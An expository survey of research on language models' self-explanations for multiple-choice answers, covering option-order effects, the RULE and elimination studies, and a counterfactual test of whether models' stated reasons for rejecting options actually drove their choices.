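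Researchers collecting self-explanations should hide the gold answer from the model and note in each record that they did so. If they also want a justification of the gold answer, they should store it in a separate field.

### Order and probability

The imaginary frisbee model from earlier always picks the last option, which a single run could not reveal. Ge and colleagues found that the order of the two gambles strongly influenced conversational models but barely affected reasoning models. Five options have 120 possible orders, but starting with one order and moving the last option to the front four times puts every option in every position once. If the model's choice follows the position, an explanation about parks and open space is unlikely to be complete.

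The dataset should also store the probability the model gave to each option. If a model chose "park" at 46% over "air" at 31%, the decision was close, and a self-explanation that dismisses "air" as absurd misrepresents it. If the model's provider does not reveal probabilities, the researcher can ask the question many times and count the answers.

XplainLLM's published list of fields doesn't include the probabilities its system calculates, which of the two models chose the answer, or which GPT model wrote the texts. A single text field holds the reasons against all four rejected options.

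### One rejection at a time

A single prompt can ask for every reason at once, which takes only one query and lets the model keep its reasons consistent. It also lets the model dismiss several options together, as some of ECQA's annotators did. Asking about each rejected option separately prevents this and makes clear which foil the explanation has to address, but the model will then produce a reason against "roof" even if "roof" played no part in its decision. A general "why?" should therefore come first, to show which options the model mentions without being asked about them.

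The prompt can also supply the form of the comparison. Paranjape and colleagues asked three annotators to explain why one answer was more likely than another in 250 commonsense examples. They turned the annotators' phrasing into templates, such as "P is ___ while Q is ___" and "Q takes longer to ___ than P", and kept those used at least ten times. When annotators tried the templates on 100 new examples, they found a suitable one more than 82% of the time.

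A language model then filled the blanks, and a second model used the completed sentences to choose an answer. The researchers put the two options into each template in random order, so the order did not reveal which was correct. To test whether the second model used the comparisons, they swapped the options, so that peanuts became sweet and raisins salty. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, which suggests that the comparisons had some influence, but not much.

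A template ensures that a sentence has the form of a contrast, but not that the contrast is true or useful. Human judges found only about four in ten of the completed sentences factually correct. Even a correct sentence can be unhelpful. For the frisbee question, a model could write "air is a gas while a park is a place", which is true but doesn't explain the choice. The templates compare the two options with each other, but a useful explanation compares how well they answer the question. A request such as "Why did you choose 'park' rather than 'air'?" gives the model more freedom to write a useful reply.

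The templates also handle only two options at a time. To apply them to CommonsenseQA, Paranjape and colleagues split each question into ten pairs of options and picked the answer by vote. Accuracy was 38.1%, compared with 37.2% without explanations. A dataset of self-explanations needs only four of the ten pairs, because every comparison includes the chosen option.

This design needs five requests per question to collect answers, one for each order of the options. Five more requests, all using one of those orders, collect a general explanation and four rejections. A final request, in which the model gives its reasons before answering, brings the total to eleven per question, or about 135,000 for the whole of CommonsenseQA. Each rejection should start from a fresh copy of the conversation, so that the context doesn't include what the model wrote about the other options.

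### One complete record

Here is an example record for a model that gets the frisbee question wrong. The model, its replies and the numbers are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Where is a frisbee in play likely to be? |
| Options, in the order shown | roof, air, park, outside, tree |
| Gold answer | air |
| Gold answer shown to the model | no |
| Model and settings | Example-8B, version 1.0, temperature 1 |
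| Prompt for the answer | "Reply with one option and nothing else." |
| Chosen option | park |
| Probabilities | park 0.46, air 0.31, outside 0.20, tree 0.02, roof 0.01 |
| Choices in the other four orders | park three times, air once |
| Choice when asked for reasons first | air |
| Prompt for the general explanation | "Why did you choose this option?" |
| General explanation | "People usually play frisbee in parks because they need open space." |
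| Prompt for each rejection | "Why did you choose 'park' rather than [option]?" |
| Rather than "air" | "A frisbee in play is sometimes in a player's hand, but it is in the park for the whole game." |
| Rather than "outside" | "A park is outside, but 'park' tells you more precisely where to look." |
| Rather than "roof" | "The game stops if the frisbee lands on a roof, but it carries on in a park." |
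| Rather than "tree" | "Somebody has to get a frisbee out of a tree before play can continue, but in a park it can simply be thrown." |
| Human rationale | ECQA's reasons for "air" and against the other four options |

The model's choice of "park" depends little on position, but it does depend on whether the model has to give reasons first. The self-explanation therefore applies to only one way of asking the question. A researcher who kept only the run in which the model gave reasons first would have recorded a correct answer.

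### When the model is wrong

The last row of the record is a problem because the human rationale and the model's self-explanation are on opposite sides for two options. The model wrote a reason against "air", but ECQA has only a reason for it. The model also wrote a reason for "park", which ECQA's annotator argued against.

The model and the annotator both rejected the other three options, "outside", "roof" and "tree", but in favour of different answers, so these rejections may be less safe to compare than they seem. ECQA's reason against "outside" is that a frisbee may be there when nobody is playing. The model could hardly use that reason, because it counts just as much against "park", the answer it chose. It objected instead that "outside" is too vague, which is sensible given that choice.

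Comparing the two sets of reasons would therefore penalise the model repeatedly for one wrong answer. It would also miss that the model's reason for rejecting "air" is rather good, since the disc spends part of the game in somebody's hand.

Users most need an accurate explanation when the model is wrong, which is a reason to keep its wrong answers in the dataset, even though leaving them out would make the comparison simpler. A researcher could pay annotators to write the missing reasons for "park" and against "air", but the annotators might not believe the answer they were defending, and ECQA already has this weakness.

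### Letting people choose first

A better source of human reasons would be people who answered the question themselves. They would see the options in a shuffled order, without the gold answer, and choose one before learning they would have to explain it. They would then answer the same prompts as the model. Someone who chose "park", for example, would explain why it was a better answer than "air", and their reasons could be compared with the model's reasons for the same choice.

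Such explanations could also show how people go wrong. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who calculates 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 and gets 11, explaining that 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, and that 1 and 10 make 11. The explanation is mathematically wrong, but it shows that the person worked from left to right and added the 10 instead of multiplying by it. An annotator who knew the correct answer and had to defend 11 would have to guess how the person reached it.

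People would need the separate prompts about rejected options at least as much as models do. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that human explanations are selective and usually mention only one or two causes. Someone asked a general "why?" will probably not mention the roof.

The main difficulty is finding enough people who make the same mistake as the model. Zelikman and colleagues give human accuracy on CommonsenseQA as 89%, so on most questions few people will choose any particular wrong option. Researchers could start with questions that divide people, such as those where Palta and colleagues found that the highest-rated option was not the gold answer. If nobody chooses the model's answer, the human field should stay empty, so that readers can at least see that no participant made the model's mistake.

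People who choose before they explain may still be wrong about why they chose, as the shoppers with the stockings were. But because the options were shuffled, the researcher could check whether people who chose "park" had just picked the last option.

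## Whether models know why a wrong option is wrong

A model may not have a reason against each option it rejects. If it recognises "air" as the right answer, it can reject the other four options because they are not "air", without being able to identify what is wrong with any of them. A researcher who asks for a reason against every rejected option assumes that the model has such reasons.

*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) tested the two abilities separately using ReClor, a collection of logic questions from graduate admission exams, each with a short passage and four options. In one passage, Trisha complains that families no longer raise children well or give adults stability, and calls for a return to traditional values. Jerod replies that families may be less stable than they were, but most people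 don't mind. The question asks what they disagree about, and the correct answer is whether the family is "adequate as it is".

One wrong option is that Trisha and Jerod disagree about whether the family is "no longer traditional". They both think that families are no longer traditional, so they can't be disagreeing about it, though the option is tempting because both mention tradition. Someone who picks the right answer may not have noticed that the two agree on this.

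### Turning reasons into questions

Kawabata and Sugawara collected human reasons like this one and turned them into a multiple-choice test called RULE. They built it in five steps.

1. They recruited 57 crowd workers who had answered at least eight of ten ReClor questions correctly and then written good reasons for the options of another.
2. Fifty of these workers wrote a one-sentence reason for each option of 1,200 questions, or 4,800 reasons in total. They could see which option was correct.
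3. Another worker saw each reason beside the question and its four options, and tried to tell which option it was about. This alignment test cut the 4,800 reasons to 3,828.
4. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote subquestions asking why a particular option was right or wrong. The four reasons for a main question became the answer options for all its subquestions. If one reason had failed the alignment test, "None of the above choices" took its place.
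5. Three workers answered each subquestion. The researchers kept it if at least two were right, or if all three chose "None of the above choices", which then became the correct answer.

This left 3,003 subquestions on 943 main questions. Of the subquestions, 785 are about why the right option is right and 2,218 are about why a wrong option is wrong.

Kawabata and Sugawara's instructions ruled out the empty rejections that some of ECQA's annotators wrote. Workers were not allowed to state that an option was wrong, and each reason had to fit only one option. Each reason also had to matter enough that the verdict on the option would change if it were false. The alignment test checked only whether people could match a reason to its option, so it would have passed "Skydive is an irrelevant answer". Kawabata and Sugawara checked 50 questions of each kind and found four reasons that did little more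 than repeat the option.

### Good at reasons for, poor at reasons against

The best model score on reasons for the right option was 90.0%, close to the human score of 93.0%. On reasons against wrong options, the best model score was 59.1% and the human score was 78.9%. Random guessing would score 25%.

The two best scores come from different models, so the gap within a single model can be wider than the gap between those scores. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The prompts for InstructGPT and LLaMA 2 70B, a large open model from Meta, began with five solved ReClor questions. The prompts for Flan-UL2, a smaller open model from Google, included none.

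| | Main questions | Why the right option is right | Why a wrong option is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 80.3 | 90.0 | 49.4 |
| InstructGPT | 71.8 | 88.4 | 57.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 56.2 | 84.5 | 59.1 |
| People | 91.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 |

Among these three models, those that were better at picking the right answer were worse at recognising what was wrong with the other options. When Kawabata and Sugawara counted only the main questions that LLaMA 2 70B had answered correctly, its score on reasons for rejection rose only slightly, from 49.4% to 50.5%.

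InstructGPT answered a main question and all its subquestions correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for people. If mistakes were independent, the scores in the table would predict about 17% for InstructGPT and 49% for people, so InstructGPT's low rate mostly reflects those scores rather than a further failure.

People also found the reasons against wrong options harder, by 14 points. ECQA's negative properties were weaker than its positive ones too, but each negative set had to reject four options at once. RULE scores each rejection separately, so the human gap must have another cause, possibly the wording of the subquestions. The one about "no longer traditional" asks what evidence suggests that Trisha and Jerod's disagreement on this point "is not valid", which is hard to follow.

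The human scores also have a small built-in advantage. The test included only subquestions that most of one group of workers had answered correctly, and a second group then produced the human scores. No similar filter removed subquestions that models often got wrong.

### More than a problem with "not"

Language models of the time often struggled with negation, which is common in the subquestions about wrong options. To test whether this explained the gap, Kawabata and Sugawara dropped the subquestions. They gave InstructGPT the passage, the main question, one of its options and the four reasons, and asked it to pick the reason that matched the option. It picked the right reason for 89.7% of the correct options and 31.5% of the wrong ones.

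When the negated questions were removed, the score on wrong options fell from 57.1% almost to the level of guessing, and the gap grew. If those questions had been the main obstacle, the score should have risen. The comparison isn't perfect, because many of the reasons also contain negations, and the subquestions had spelled out what sort of reason to look for. Still, the wording of the questions is unlikely to explain the gap.

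InstructGPT may have picked the reason for the right answer regardless of which option it was asked about. A model that always did this would score 100% on correct options and 0% on wrong ones. Kawabata and Sugawara similarly suspect that the model infers the right answer without properly telling the wrong ones apart. If so, the 89.7% on correct options is less impressive than it looks, since it would partly reflect a habit of picking the right answer's reason whatever the question.

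Another check casts doubt on the scores for rejection. Given five example subquestions, InstructGPT recognised 63.0% of the reasons against wrong options with the passage and 64.7% without it, whereas removing the passage lowered its score on the main questions by about 30 points. It was probably matching words in the subquestion to words in the reasons. The instructions had made this easier by encouraging workers to include some of each option's content. So even a score of about 60% may overstate how well the model followed the argument.

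### Reasons that made the model worse

InstructGPT's accuracy on the main questions fell from 72.2% to 66.0% when Kawabata and Sugawara added the human reasons for elimination to the prompt, even though good reasons against all three wrong options should be enough to answer a four-option question. Adding the reason for selecting the right option instead raised its accuracy to 91.4%. With both kinds, it scored 89.6%, so the reasons for elimination slightly lowered accuracy even alongside a reason that nearly revealed the answer.

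Doctors' reasons against wrong exam options did help Mistral, but Alonso and colleagues had trained it on such commentaries, which often rejected options by number. RULE's workers were not allowed to say whether an option was right or wrong, so InstructGPT had to work out which option each reason concerned and that the reason counted against that option. It was bad at both, and may have taken a sentence about a wrong option as a sign that the option was relevant.

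InstructGPT also wrote worse reasons than humans did. Kawabata and Sugawara had it write reasons for 50 options, shuffled each with the human reason for the same option, and judged which was more specific and more necessary to the verdict. They preferred the human reason 35 times and the model's 15 times. The model did best when the passage stated the reason explicitly, and struggled when the reason depended on an unstated assumption. In five of the 15 cases where they preferred the model's reason, the human reason was unsatisfactory, so they estimate that about 10% of their dataset may be poor. Fifty comparisons are enough to show that the human reasons were better overall, but not to show how the model did on reasons for and against separately.

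### Picking the wrong answer on purpose

RULE depends on how people phrased their reasons, but Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, used a test that needs only the answer key. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, including CommonsenseQA, and left each with the correct answer and one wrong option. They asked models to identify the correct answer in one run and the incorrect answer in another.

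When a question has two options and exactly one is right, a model should make the same decision whether it is told to choose the correct option or the incorrect one. For example, if the question is "Where would excitement not be allowed?" and the options are "hockey game" and "library", anyone who thinks "library" is correct must also think "hockey game" is incorrect. A model that chooses "library" under both instructions has labeled the same option both correct and incorrect.

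Each prompt began with ten solved examples, which gave only the answer in one version and included reasoning before it in another. The elimination examples explained what was wrong with one option without discussing whether the other was right. Otherwise the model could have picked the correct option as usual and then named the other one. In the example for the library question, the explanation is that hockey games are full of excited fans, so excitement is allowed there.

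This rule sometimes forced the researchers to overstate their case. One question is what else families do together when they first wake up, besides reading the newspaper, and the options are "go for a walk" and "eat breakfast". In their example, the researchers reject the walk because people who have just woken up are tired and indoors, so they "could not go for a walk". But many dog owners go for a walk soon after waking. A walk is only a less typical answer than breakfast, but the rule kept the researchers from mentioning breakfast.

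All seven models scored lower on elimination (picking the wrong option) than on direct answers, on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 with reasoning scored 93.7% on direct answers and 85.3% on elimination. The smaller LLaMA 2 13B, without reasoning, fell from 85.8% to 26.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain that score. The model must have recognised the right answer in most cases and named it anyway, despite being given ten examples of picking the wrong one.

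GPT-3.5 reached the same answer directly and by elimination on 86.0% of the CommonsenseQA questions. The models' outputs are slightly random, so Balepur and colleagues also ran each strategy twice. The two runs matched 97.6% of the time for direct answers and 93.3% for elimination, so randomness accounts for only part of the disagreement between strategies. Combined with the accuracy scores, the 86.0% implies that only the direct answer was right on roughly 11% of questions, and only the elimination on roughly 3%.

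Mistakes build up when there are more options to remove. Without reasoning, LLaMA 2 70B answered 81.4% of the five-option questions correctly when it picked an answer directly. When it removed one option at a time until one was left, that last option was correct 63.6% of the time. For LLaMA 2 13B, the last option was correct only 5.6% of the time, well below the 20% expected from random removal.

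### True statements, wrong conclusion

Balepur and colleagues also read a sample of the explanations that led the three largest models to eliminate the right answer. Most of the failures were either faulty reasoning or what they call misaligned rationales, which support an option instead of rejecting it or give no reason for rejecting it.

In one misaligned rationale, the model explains its answer to a question about whether a nucleic acid or a carbohydrate has no carbon-nitrogen bond. It says that carbohydrates consist of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, with no nitrogen, and concludes that "carbohydrate" is therefore the incorrect answer. The description of carbohydrates is true and would be a good explanation for choosing that option.

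Some explanations used faulty reasoning. Asked whether sand or grass retains more energy from the sun, a model rejected sand, the correct answer, because it conducts heat poorly. Other explanations only restated the verdict. One rejected the Sun as the body orbited by a belt of asteroids because the Sun "is not orbited by a belt of asteroids". A few referred to things that were not in the question, such as one that gave "neutral" as the incorrect answer when it was not an option. The remaining failures came from questions that were defective or unsuited to the process of elimination.

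When the same models answered directly, their mistakes came mostly from faulty reasoning and much less often from a misaligned rationale. This suggests that they sometimes lost track of the instruction to find the wrong option, particularly when the question contained a "not". The elimination scores therefore reflect both misreading the task and having no good reason against an option. RULE's follow-up separates these two problems somewhat better. Balepur and colleagues speculate that training text explains why an answer is right far more often than why one is wrong, which could contribute to both problems.

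### When a rejection needs the answer

Some options are hard to reject without first finding the right one. Balepur and colleagues give the example of 2 + 2 × 2, with the options 4 and 6. To explain why 6 is right, a model multiplies 2 by 2 and adds 2. To explain why 4 is wrong, it has to do the same calculation and then point out that the result is not 4, because nothing else is wrong with that option.

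The "reason" against 4 is really a reason for 6, so asking for it separately provides no new information about the model.

This does not apply to all arithmetic. In another question, a runner covers 3,000 metres in ten minutes, and the options for the average speed are 5 and 100 metres per second. Balepur and colleagues class this question as unsuitable for elimination, but a reader can dismiss 100 metres per second without calculation because nobody runs that fast. Only a believable wrong number has to be compared with the right answer, as "park" does.

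### Newer models

Balepur and colleagues, who did not test GPT-4, noticed that the gap narrowed as models got larger and thought it might narrow further. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares ways of scoring multiple-choice tests, supports this for the best later models. It covers 31 models and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. One prompt asks for the right answer and another asks for a list of all the wrong options. The elimination score is the share of the wrong options that the model lists, or zero if it also lists the right answer.

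These are some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum, on MMLU, a set of questions from 57 mostly academic subjects.

| Model | Picking the right answer | Eliminating wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 90.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 86.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4 | 14.2 |

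The gap nearly disappears for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It is also much smaller for the version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering than for the version that does not. More generally, larger models and reasoning models were less likely to eliminate an option they had picked as the answer in the other run.

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because the elimination score gives partial credit and penalises ruling out too few options. On SuperGPQA, a harder set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 scored 76.5% for picking the right answer and 78.8% for eliminating wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B's 14.2% is at least partly due to this penalty, since it ruled out fewer options on MMLU than any other model. It also scored close to zero when asked to give a probability for each option, so unfamiliar answer formats may have been a problem too.

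A model can also get a high elimination score without having reasons for rejecting the wrong options, by finding the right answer and listing the rest. Balepur and colleagues wrote their examples to prevent this shortcut. GPT-5's score of 92.5% shows that it rarely contradicts itself about which options are wrong, but not that it could explain why they are wrong.

A model can also score about the same at picking right options and at ruling out wrong ones, yet succeed on different questions. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked two small open models either which option was correct or which were incorrect. On questions from 17 MMLU subjects, Qwen-2.5-7B was right 65.52% of the time when selecting and 65.38% when eliminating. But of the questions it got right in at least one way, it got only about 75% right in both. It therefore got roughly 56% of all questions right both ways,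 9% only by selection and 9% only by elimination. The other model, GLM-4-9B, was better at elimination (68.74%) than at selection (66.47%), and the questions it got right in each way overlapped even less.

Gao and colleagues then ended each prompt with a marker that had no learned meaning and recorded the model's internal activity at that position. Asking for the right option and asking for the wrong ones produced clearly different activity in the middle layers. Copying the activity from one run into the other changed some of the answers and raised accuracy slightly in both directions. For these models at least, the process of identifying wrong options is not simply the process of identifying the right one with the answer reversed. Asking a model which options it rejects may therefore put it in a different state from the one in which it made its choice.

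Answering by elimination can still make models that work with images less accurate. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) had models reject three options and choose the remaining one, hoping to make them examine the picture more closely. It reports that accuracy dropped in every model. On one test with pictures of birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64.9% to 52.8%.

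### Taking the right answer away

A model cannot find the right answer and reject the rest if the right answer is not listed. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions, most of which originally had ten options. In the prompt, they told models to abstain if no option was valid and said that a wrong choice would lose a point.

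They then counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs, when the correct answer was among the options. With that answer missing, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option in 10.2% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 12.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. The models only had to recognize that their result was not on the list, but they sometimes chose another number instead.

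Raising the stated penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini, which chose a wrong option about 13% of the time in both cases. Telling it explicitly that there might be no valid option helped more. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, the model chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time.

On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 42.2% of the cases it had previously solved. Kim and Jung caution against comparing this directly with the mathematics result, since the two sets differ in size and in the number of options. Some remaining options may also be like "park", which is wrong only while "air" is on the list. They filtered out questions where a remaining option might be valid, but accept that some ambiguity may be left. Sums are a better test because 4 is still a wrong answer to 2 + 2 ×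 2 when 6 is removed.

These newer tests score which options a model rejects, but not its reasons. RULE does score reasons, but no published study appears to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026, so its 59.1% result applies to models from 2023 and earlier. Current models would very probably do better. The questions are public, so a new run would be easy, but recent models may have seen them in training. A new run should also test the subquestions without the passage, since InstructGPT did just as well on them without reading it.

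## Testing the stated reason for a rejection

A model can give a good reason for rejecting an option and still have rejected it for another reason. Often the stated reason is that the option lacks something, and a researcher can test that. Suppose a model turns down a job applicant and gives as its reason that the CV doesn't mention a driving licence. The researcher adds a licence to the CV and asks again. If the model still turns the applicant down, the missing licence was not the whole reason. If it now accepts the applicant, the missing licence may have been the real reason.

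Rastogi ran this kind of test on 2WikiMultihopQA, a collection of questions whose options each come with a short text from Wikipedia, or profile. (The frisbee question would not do, because "park" has no profile to add anything to.)

### A film nobody had asked about

Llama-3.1-8B had to answer which director died later, the director of *The Hole* (1960) or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru*. It was given six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When Rastogi asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, a silent film from 1921, "because the profile does not mention the director's death".

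This is a strange reason, because the question isn't about *The Hole*, which was not among the six options. The model may have mistaken the 1921 film for it. But the profile did leave out the director's death, so Rastogi added a sentence stating that *The Hole in the Wall* was "Rollin's final film, as the director died in 2010". The sentence came from the profile of *Le Masque de la Méduse*, another of the six films, with the title swapped. It is false of the 1921 film, but it still tests the stated reason, which was only that the profile didn't mention the director's death.

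The model then chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason. Its complaint seems to have affected its choice, even though there was a much better reason to reject the film.

### Five versions of each question

One switch proves little, because any new sentence might have caused it. Rastogi therefore asked each question in five versions, including one with an irrelevant sentence added. In the film example, that sentence described the film as the 39th season of Chile's second football division.

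| Added sentence | Profile it went into | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* (the film the model had ruled out) | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Chilean football | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Subterraneans* (a film the model had not mentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Chilean football | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

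Rerunning the unedited version shows whether the model would have changed its answer without the edit. Rastogi removed the usual randomness by having the models always pick the most probable next piece of text, and all 1,264 original choices stayed the same.

The football sentence shows whether the model reacts to any addition of about the same length. Moving the sentence about the director's death to *The Subterraneans* shows whether the model favours whichever film has that sentence. If it does, the switch may have little to do with the model's explanation about *The Hole in the Wall*. The football sentence also has to be added to *The Subterraneans*, because additions may affect the model's choice more in some profiles than in others. Rastogi added this last control after a small early run in which the models moved towards an unmentioned option almost as often as towards the one they had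 named.

Before a model saw an item, a program checked it. The program confirmed, for example, that the fact was missing before the edit and present afterwards, that the two sentences were of similar length, and that no person's death came before their birth. The edits never changed the correct answer's profile, so the test excluded the 18.8% of items Rastogi attempted in which the model had ruled out the correct answer. The test therefore does not cover the rejections that led a model to a wrong answer, which are the ones a user would most want to check.

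### Reasons on request

Models seldom give this kind of reason unless asked. In Rastogi's pilot with three models and 40 questions, the rate of contrastive rejections was 20.8% unprompted and 72.5% when models were asked which option they had ruled out and what that option's profile lacked. Accuracy was nearly the same (68.4% and 68.2%, respectively), but individual choices may still have changed, as they did when Ge and colleagues asked models to explain their gambles.

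All the rejections in the main experiment were answers to such a request, so the missing fact a model named may not have affected its choice.

In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the fact that the model's explanation described as missing. The rate was almost the same for volunteered rejections (31.6%) and requested ones (31.8%), but the pilot produced only about 25 volunteered rejections, so the first figure is based on only a few cases. An explanation that is wrong about the profile can still give the model's actual reason for the rejection. For example, the model may have overlooked a date and rejected the option for lacking one. The repair test cannot show whether this happened, because there is no missing fact to add.

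### Twenty-five against seven

The main run had three parts. The first used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions with four options. The second used three other models, also on questions with four options, and the third used the original three models on questions with six options.

In the first part, about 380 items gave readable answers with both the relevant and the irrelevant sentence in the profile of the named rival (the option the model had ruled out). In most of them the type of sentence made no difference, because the model switched to the rival after both or after neither. The comparison depends on the other 32. In 25 of these, the model switched after the relevant sentence but not after the irrelevant one, and in 7 it did the reverse. The matched-pairs odds ratio is one count divided by the other:

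25 / 7 = 3.57

If the two sentences worked equally well, the ratio would be 1 and each of the 32 items would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would then occur about 0.2% of the time (p = 0.0021). But Rastogi made twelve comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will have a low p-value by luck. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on. This p-value was the third smallest, so it is multiplied by 10 and becomes 0.021, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result also holds when any one of the three models is left out.

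An odds ratio of 3.57 may make the effect seem larger than it is. The relevant sentence produced 18 more switches than the irrelevant one, a difference of just under 5% of the items. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is also wide, from 1.54 to 8.26.

Supplying the missing fact usually did not change the model's choice. Across the whole run, 594 items combined a question about which date came earlier or later with a sentence that supplied a date. Rastogi counted 59 switches to the named rival among them, so about nine times in ten the model kept its answer even though the reason it had given for rejecting the rival no longer applied.

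### The other comparisons

For each comparison, the table gives the two counts, then the odds ratio and the corrected p-value. In one cell, the second count is larger because more switches went to the unmentioned option than to the rival.

| Comparison | First three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant v irrelevant sentence, at the named rival | 25 v 7 (3.57, p = 0.021) | 10 v 6 (1.67, p = 1.00) | 32 v 15 (2.13, p = 0.149) |
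| Relevant v irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned option | 17 v 6 (2.83, p = 0.243) | 13 v 4 (3.25, p = 0.245) | 22 v 5 (4.40, p = 0.017) |
| Relevant sentence, at the rival v at an unmentioned option | 34 v 18 (1.89, p = 0.243) | 15 v 18 (0.83, p = 1.00) | 51 v 25 (2.04, p = 0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rival v at an unmentioned option | 19 v 9 (2.11, p = 0.349) | 11 v 9 (1.22, p = 1.00) | 36 v 9 (4.00, p = 0.0008) |

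The main result did not replicate in the second set of models. That test had only 16 informative items, though, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and Rastogi found no reliable difference between the two sets. In a further check with Phi-3.5-mini and Granite-3.0-8B, the difference in choices was in the same direction as in the first set but was not significant (p = 0.096).

The relevant sentence worked about as well when added to an option the model had never mentioned. Across the three parts combined, it produced 39 more switches than the irrelevant sentence when added to the named rival and 37 more when added to the unmentioned option. This counts against the idea that the sentence works by answering a particular complaint. The complaint could instead reflect a general requirement that any film can meet, such as "the profile must give the director's death", but the same numbers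 would appear if the models simply preferred profiles with more facts relevant to the question.

The strongest result came from the irrelevant sentence, which has nothing to do with the stated reason. In 36 items with six options, the model switched to the named rival when the sentence was added to it, but did not switch to the unmentioned option when the sentence was added there. The reverse happened in 9 items. For example, a model that rejects a film for lacking a date may switch to it after reading that it is a season of Chilean football.

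All of these results come from one author and one English-language collection. The main run used six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, four of which are versions of Qwen or derive from it. Nearly all the missing facts were dates of birth, dates of death, parents or directors.

### When the program misread the answer

The test needs no human or language-model judge, but a program still has to extract the choice from each reply. Rastogi's original program recorded the option the model had just rejected as its choice in 17.1% of the replies that a separate rule could check.

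In the film example, the model's reply after the football sentence began with *Nootrukku Nooru* and went on to rule out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice. If Rastogi had not caught the error, six of the twelve comparisons would have come out significant instead of four.

Any study of rejections runs this risk, because a reply that explains a rejection has to mention the rejected option. Rastogi found eight defects in the programs altogether, corrected three and measured how common the other five were. One rule treated the letters "son" as a sign that a rejection concerned someone's parents, so it also matched "person" and "Johnson".

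One of the four surviving results is fragile for a different reason, because its significance depends on the 15.7% of items in which the model only ranked the rival below its choice, without saying that anything was missing. When these items are excluded, the relevant sentence no longer works significantly better at the named rival than at the unmentioned option.

### From a changed choice to a working reason

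Suppose a model does switch after the missing fact appears. To conclude that the stated reason produced the original rejection, we need five premises:

1. The choice would not have changed without the edit.
2. The content of the sentence changed it, and new text in that place would not have been enough.
3. Within that content, the fact the model had called missing made the difference.
4. The fact removed an objection, and did not merely turn the rival into a better answer.
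5. The same objection had decided the original choice.

The unedited version supports the first premise well for these models. Large models may be just as steady. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra changed its original answer to a moral question in only 2 of 24,000 replays, and many of the replays included a line that doubted or disputed the answer.

**Salience and the runner-up.** A new sentence may attract a model to an option just by making it stand out. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which studies questions with misleading numbers in them, offers a simple model of how distractions compete with evidence:

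Z = μ − Λ + ε

Here μ is the strength of the evidence for the sensible answer, Λ is the total pull of the distractions, and ε is chance variation. The model gives the sensible answer when Z is above zero. A distraction doesn't change the answer when μ is large, but even a small one is enough to change it when μ is close to zero.

The named rival is often the runner-up, so it needs only a small gain to become the top choice. With six options, the models gave it an average probability of 0.140 before any edit, compared with 0.060 for the unmentioned option. In other experiments, irrelevant material also had the most effect on close decisions. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), an unhelpful extra option changed the top choice of a model called Jev in 5% to 6% of all items but in 14% to 16% of contested ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant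 Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant text shifted GPT-4.1's probabilities by about 10% in ambiguous dilemmas and by less than 2% in clear ones. A small Llama model's probabilities, however, shifted more in the clear dilemmas.

Rastogi tried to remove the runner-up's advantage by keeping only items where the two options started with fairly similar probabilities. The irrelevant sentence still worked better when applied to the runner-up, by 8 items to 1, but nearly all the items came from Llama. When the starting probabilities were even closer, the split was 4 to 0, which is too few items to support a conclusion.

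On average, the irrelevant sentence raised the probability of the named rival less than that of the unmentioned option, but it had the opposite effect on choices. Rastogi tested three explanations for this difference and found support for none.

The runner-up's advantage cannot explain the 25-to-7 split, because both sentences went into the same profile. But it makes a switch less informative, since a model that was already close to choosing the runner-up needed only a small change to switch.

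**Fluency and other differences.** The sentence about Rollin reads like part of a film profile, while the one about football doesn't. On average, the relevant and irrelevant sentences differed by a factor of about three in how predictable each token was to the models. In the third of items where the two sentences were most similar in predictability, the odds ratio in the first part fell to 2.00, with p = 0.099 even before correction.

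Another difference, which mattered less, was that the relevant sentence named one of the other options in 28.0% of items, compared with 4.3% for the irrelevant sentence. Among the items Rastogi could reconstruct, leaving out those that named another option raised the odds ratio from 3.14 to 4.75.

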